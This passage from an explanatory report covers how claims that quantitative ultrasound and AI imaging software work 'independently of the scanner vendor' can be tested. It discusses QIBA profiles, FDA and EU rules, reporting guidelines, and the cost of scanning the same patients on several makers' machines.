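A profile starts with a numerical claim. Some claims state how far a single reading may be from the true value. Others concern a change between two readings, like the shear wave limits for the liver. The profile then lists what the scanner, the software and each member of staff must do for the claim to hold, and describes tests to check that they do it.

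In an invented profile for GLS, the claim might be that a fall of 2.5 points or more between two scans on the same device is a real change, with 95% confidence. For this claim to hold, the scanner would have to save at least 50 frames per second, and the program would have to report mid-wall strain at end-systole. The sonographer would have to use the same depth at both visits, and the cardiologist would have to reject recordings with poor tracking.

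The program's maker could test it on simulated hearts with known strain. A sonographer could then test the clinic's own measurements by scanning 35 volunteers twice. To support the 2.5-point claim, the repeatability coefficient would have to be about 2.0 points or less, because with so few people the true value could easily be a quarter higher than the estimate. If the clinic later bought a scanner that saves only 30 frames per second, the claim would no longer apply there.

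QIBA also graded its profiles by the evidence behind them. Stage 1 is public comment, and at Stage 2 experts have agreed on the text. At Stage 3, clinics have shown that they can carry out the procedures. At Stage 4, clinics that followed the profile have achieved the claimed performance, and Stage 5 requires the same in wider clinical use. A Stage 2 profile can therefore contain a precise performance figure that no clinic has yet reproduced.

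QIBA's website lists both certification services and self-attestation, in which companies or clinics declare their own conformance. A buyer who hears that a scanner "conforms to the QIBA profile" should ask who did the tests and which stage the profile had reached.

### QIBA's two successors

On 22 December 2023, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) stopped providing staff for QIBA's biomarker committees, and its new Quantitative Imaging Committee (QUIC) took over QIBA's governance. RSNA wanted to move beyond writing profiles and get hospitals and clinical trials to use them. QUIC would oversee one to three biomarker groups and consider endorsing outside groups' profiles that had reached Stage 2. The other QIBA groups could continue without RSNA staff.

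The handover made it harder to compare vendors. RSNA stopped maintaining QIBA's shared data warehouse and told contributors to find other places for their data if they needed them. It also postponed volunteer conformance checks until someone found a sustainable way to run them, although outside companies could continue such checks case by case. According to RSNA's *Quantitative Imaging Committee (QUIC)* page, the committee's current duties are mostly education, outreach and work with vendors and other organisations.

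A second successor, the Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition (QMIC), launched in November 2025 as an independent nonprofit. Carey reports in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* that it has more than 300 volunteer experts in 15 committees, covering ultrasound, MRI, CT and nuclear medicine. QMIC plans to turn QIBA's profiles into guidelines for the whole process, from a hospital's readiness to the final analysis. It also wants simpler conformance tests, routine phantom checks and designated centres of excellence. It plans to have manufacturers build conforming settings into their scanners' presets so that sonographers wouldn't have to enter them by hand.

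QMIC can't do all of this without the makers. Its co-president, Gudrun Zahlmann, told Carey that makers must be willing to disclose and standardise the settings that affect accuracy. Some of these settings are part of proprietary algorithms that makers regard as a competitive advantage, and QMIC, as a nonprofit, can't force makers to reveal them.

Progress is possible despite secrecy, since average GLS converged even though the companies kept their tracking methods secret. But secrecy makes it much harder to find out why two devices disagree about one patient, or to predict what an update will do. Confidential disclosure is a possible compromise, and manufacturers have already accepted it for the probe settings used for the simulated heart recordings.

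### What the FDA asks about scanners

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including most software that measures disease from images. Federal law and regulations on marketing, labelling and the reporting of serious injuries are binding. The FDA's guidance documents describe the agency's current thinking but are not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

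FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) covers measurements that a person or a program makes from images. It lists the scanner's manufacturer, model and software version as possible sources of error. Under the guidance, companies should state any restrictions on which scanner makes and models can supply images, and should set acceptance criteria before collecting data.

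They should also report the measurement's uncertainty, preferably on the screen. If repeat error in GLS has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, as in the earlier example, the screen could show 17% ± 1.8 points instead of 17%. For comparison with a reading from another maker's scanner, the device and interaction effects in that example would widen the range to ± 2.8 points.

The FDA recommends more thorough testing for fully automated software, because no expert has the chance to correct its mistakes. It also warns that better reproducibility may not mean better accuracy. In the pig-heart experiment, reproducibility improved but accuracy did not.

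The guidance sets no general pass mark because the FDA considers the uses of imaging measurement tools too varied. In one example, a company requires its lesion-measuring tool to have a bias below 10% for lesions of 3 to 20 mm. The guidance does not cover grades, yes-or-no classifications, or the step from a measurement to a patient's risk of disease.

FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, does cover scores and categories. It also goes further on scanners, and recommends that labelling list compatible devices or give their specifications, and that companies report performance separately by the equipment that acquired the data. The draft describes the shortcut problem with an example in which every patient with the disease was imaged on the same instrument.

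Under the draft, test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. But three hospitals in different states may all use GE scanners, so a company could follow this advice without testing on any other maker's scanners.

The FDA doesn't require statistically precise results for each type of equipment unless the company makes a specific claim about that group. It then wants enough patients in the group to support the claim. The same rule could reasonably apply to a phrase such as "6 Vendors Validated", which would need enough patients for each of the six makers.

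The FDA draft's nearest equivalent to a test of interchangeability is a precision study, which measures repeatability and reproducibility. The FDA recommends these studies only where feasible and appropriate, and cites radiation exposure as a reason to omit them. That is a good reason in mammography but not in ultrasound, which uses no ionizing radiation.

In the draft, the FDA also suggests a worst-case check for programs that reject poor images, which counts every rejected image as an error. Suppose program A rejects 20 of 100 patients' images and classifies 75 of the other 80 correctly, while program B rejects 5 and classifies 83 of the other 95 correctly. A is more accurate on the images it accepts, at 94% against 87%, but the worst-case check gives 75% for A and 83% for B. If companies did this check separately for each scanner maker's images, buyers could see whether a program did well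 on one scanner because it rejected the difficult cases.

FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the draft on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so a company can treat the draft as a sign of what reviewers may ask, but not as settled policy.

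### Changes to the AI and changes to the scanner

A company that sells an AI program in the US can ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. It then doesn't need a new marketing application for changes that the authorised plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). These plans have a basis in law, but the FDA's recommendations on what to put in them are nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA first finalised the recommendations in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

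The guidance is about changes to the AI software. A plan may include support for additional imaging systems, according to StarFish Medical, a medical device developer. For example, the maker of a strain program for GE and Philips images could describe in advance how it will test the program on Canon images and what result will count as a pass. If the program passes, the maker can add support for Canon images. To support a claim of interchangeability, the test should include patients scanned on both the old and the new machines.

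In the Scottish mammography study, an upgrade changed the Hologic machines but not Kheiron's program, Mia. If the same thing happened in the US, Kheiron would have no change of its own to put through a plan. A plan might let the company adjust its threshold afterwards, but someone would first have to notice that the threshold was wrong.

A scanner maker can use such a plan for AI functions built into its own machine. The FDA's fiscal 2026 A-list also included guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. A plan of that kind might cover a scanner upgrade, but it would presumably address the scanner's own performance, not the results of other companies' AI.

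The January 2025 draft addresses part of this gap. In it, the FDA warns that the systems supplying an AI program's data may change without users noticing, and recommends that companies monitor both the inputs and the results. The FDA generally doesn't require companies to submit a monitoring plan for products that enter the market through the 510(k) route, which requires showing substantial equivalence to an existing product. For some other products, it can make monitoring a binding condition of approval.

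If an AI program's compatibility list names a scanner model but no software version, a hospital that upgrades the scanner's software is still using the program as labelled, even if the images have changed. Adding the version to the list puts the upgraded scanner outside the tested set, which gives the hospital and the developer a clear reason to recheck the program.

### European law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is binding and has applied since May 2021. Devices that measure or diagnose must be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and makers must state the limits of accuracy. When a product works with other equipment, the combination must be safe and must not impair the product's performance. The instructions must identify suitable equipment or any known restrictions on combining them. Makers must also keep collecting evidence about a product after it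 goes on sale.

These duties apply to a strain program that depends on other companies' scanners. But the regulation sets no numerical limit for differences between scanners and doesn't require scanning the same patients on several of them. The company proposes the evidence, and for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body (an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices) decides whether that evidence is good enough.

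The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements on training data, accuracy and robustness for high-risk AI, which includes much medical software. The original text applied these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has since proposed a delay. In December 2026, companies' legal obligations therefore still came mainly from the Medical Device Regulation.

### What authors have to report

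Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include in a paper. They are recommendations, though a journal can make them a condition of publication. The three most relevant here are CLAIM for AI in medical imaging, STARD-AI for the accuracy of diagnostic tests that use AI, and TRIPOD+AI for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome.

CLAIM (updated in 2024) asks authors to describe how the images were acquired, including the manufacturer and, for ultrasound, the frequency. STARD-AI (2025) also asks about the equipment and software that captured the data. TRIPOD+AI (2024) applies to all kinds of patient data and has no separate item for scanners, but it does ask authors who compared performance between groups, such as hospitals, to report any differences.

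These guidelines govern how authors describe a study. None requires a study to include several makers or to scan the same patients twice, so a paper can follow them even if every image came from one model of GE scanner. Even so, full scanner details would have made the PanEcho and EchoPrime results easier to judge.

### Evidence for each of the four claims

The table below combines the four meanings of "vendor-independent" with the study designs and statistics from the earlier sections. No official body has published it.

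| Evidence | Opens the files | Accurate on several makers' images | Interchangeable | Works on untested devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and versions named | Makers, models and file formats | Every device in the test | Every device in the claim | The tested devices, and the range of new ones that the claim covers |
| Same patients on several devices | Not needed | Helpful, not essential | Essential, with repeat scans on each | Essential if the claim is that patients can switch |
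| Margin set in advance | Share of files that must open correctly | Largest acceptable error on each device | Largest acceptable average difference, and share of patients who may differ by more than a stated amount | The same margins, and the share of devices that must pass |
| Results per device | Success on each file format | Error against a reference on each device, with its uncertainty | Differences for every pair of devices | Results on each device kept out of development |
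| Failures | Files that don't open, or lose frames or detail | Patients without a result on each device | Patients without a result on either device, counted as disagreements | Patients without a result on each new device |
| Untested devices | No claim | No claim | No claim | Many devices, including all the devices of some makers |
| Recheck plan | After a change of file format | After an update, against the reference | After an update, with scans before and after | Regular tests on newly released devices |

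A company that claims both accuracy and interchangeability needs evidence for both. If it claims only compatibility, it needs very little evidence, as long as its advertising makes clear that it claims nothing more.

For most of these rows, no organization seems to have set a general numerical rule. This includes the largest acceptable difference between two scanners, the smallest number of makers or patients per maker, the acceptable failure rate, and the time between rechecks. The FDA suggests three clinical sites, but that is a number of hospitals, not scanners.

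The FDA is right that one limit can't suit every measure. A difference of 1 percentage point is tolerable in GLS but would be large for a fat fraction near the 5% that separates normal from fatty liver. A society can still choose a limit for a single measure, much as QIBA did for shear wave speed. The cardiology societies already say how large a fall in GLS should prompt doctors to consider treatment, so they are well placed to say how much of that fall a change of scanner may account for. Until they do, each developer will have to choose its own limit and explain it.

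### Whether such studies cost too much

Companies can reasonably object that scanning the same patients on every maker's machine is expensive. The 2025 strain comparison had only 62 participants, but it required six scanners in one room for a week, 15 sonographers, and specialists from the companies.

A developer might need more patients than that. Suppose six devices agree perfectly on average, and the differences between any two have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 62 patients, each pair has about a 98% chance of passing a 1-point margin, but the chance that all 15 pairs pass could be as low as 65%. With 100 patients, that lower limit rises to nearly 99%. Scanning each of the 100 patients twice on every device would mean 1,200 scans. At 15 minutes each, they would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks' work for one sonographer.

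This is a substantial cost for a small company, but developers could share it. If ten of them used one collection of repeat scans, each would pay for 120. They could use the recordings from the 2025 study this way now, if the researchers and participants allowed it.

Developers who can see the images in a shared collection might tune their programs to them, so a neutral organisation should hold the files and run each program itself. It would also have to add new scans regularly, since a collection from 2023 can't show how a program performs on a scanner released in 2026. This work needs long-term funding, without which the collection could close, as QIBA's data warehouse did.

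Phantoms are cheaper still and easy to rescan after every update. The FDA values them because their true properties are known, but it cautions that they simplify reality and may not reflect how a device performs in patients. In the liver studies, the limit for a change of scanner was about three times as wide in patients as in phantoms. An AI model trained on real hearts may also respond unpredictably to a phantom. Phantoms therefore can't replace patients in a test of interchangeability.

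The simplest way for a developer to save money on testing is to make a narrower claim. A developer who names two devices has to test one pair instead of 15, which could take about 35 patients. The FDA's 2022 guidance supports narrow claims. For example, if a program accepts only images with pixels smaller than 1 mm, the FDA doesn't expect its maker to test images with larger pixels. A narrow claim also lets a useful program reach patients sooner, and the developer can add devices later.

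Narrow claims can disadvantage hospitals that use scanners from smaller makers. Developers will probably test the most common scanners first, so these hospitals may have to wait longer or do their own tests. An untested broad claim would still be worse, because these hospitals would have just as little evidence for their scanners and be less likely to realise it.

The objection about cost is strongest when the claim is that a program will work on untested devices, because few companies could arrange tests on dozens of randomly chosen ones. It is much weaker when the claim is that a few named ultrasound machines are interchangeable, because repeat scans are harmless and a wrong answer could change a patient's treatment. A developer who can't afford the study can leave out the claim and still sell the program for patients who stay on one device.
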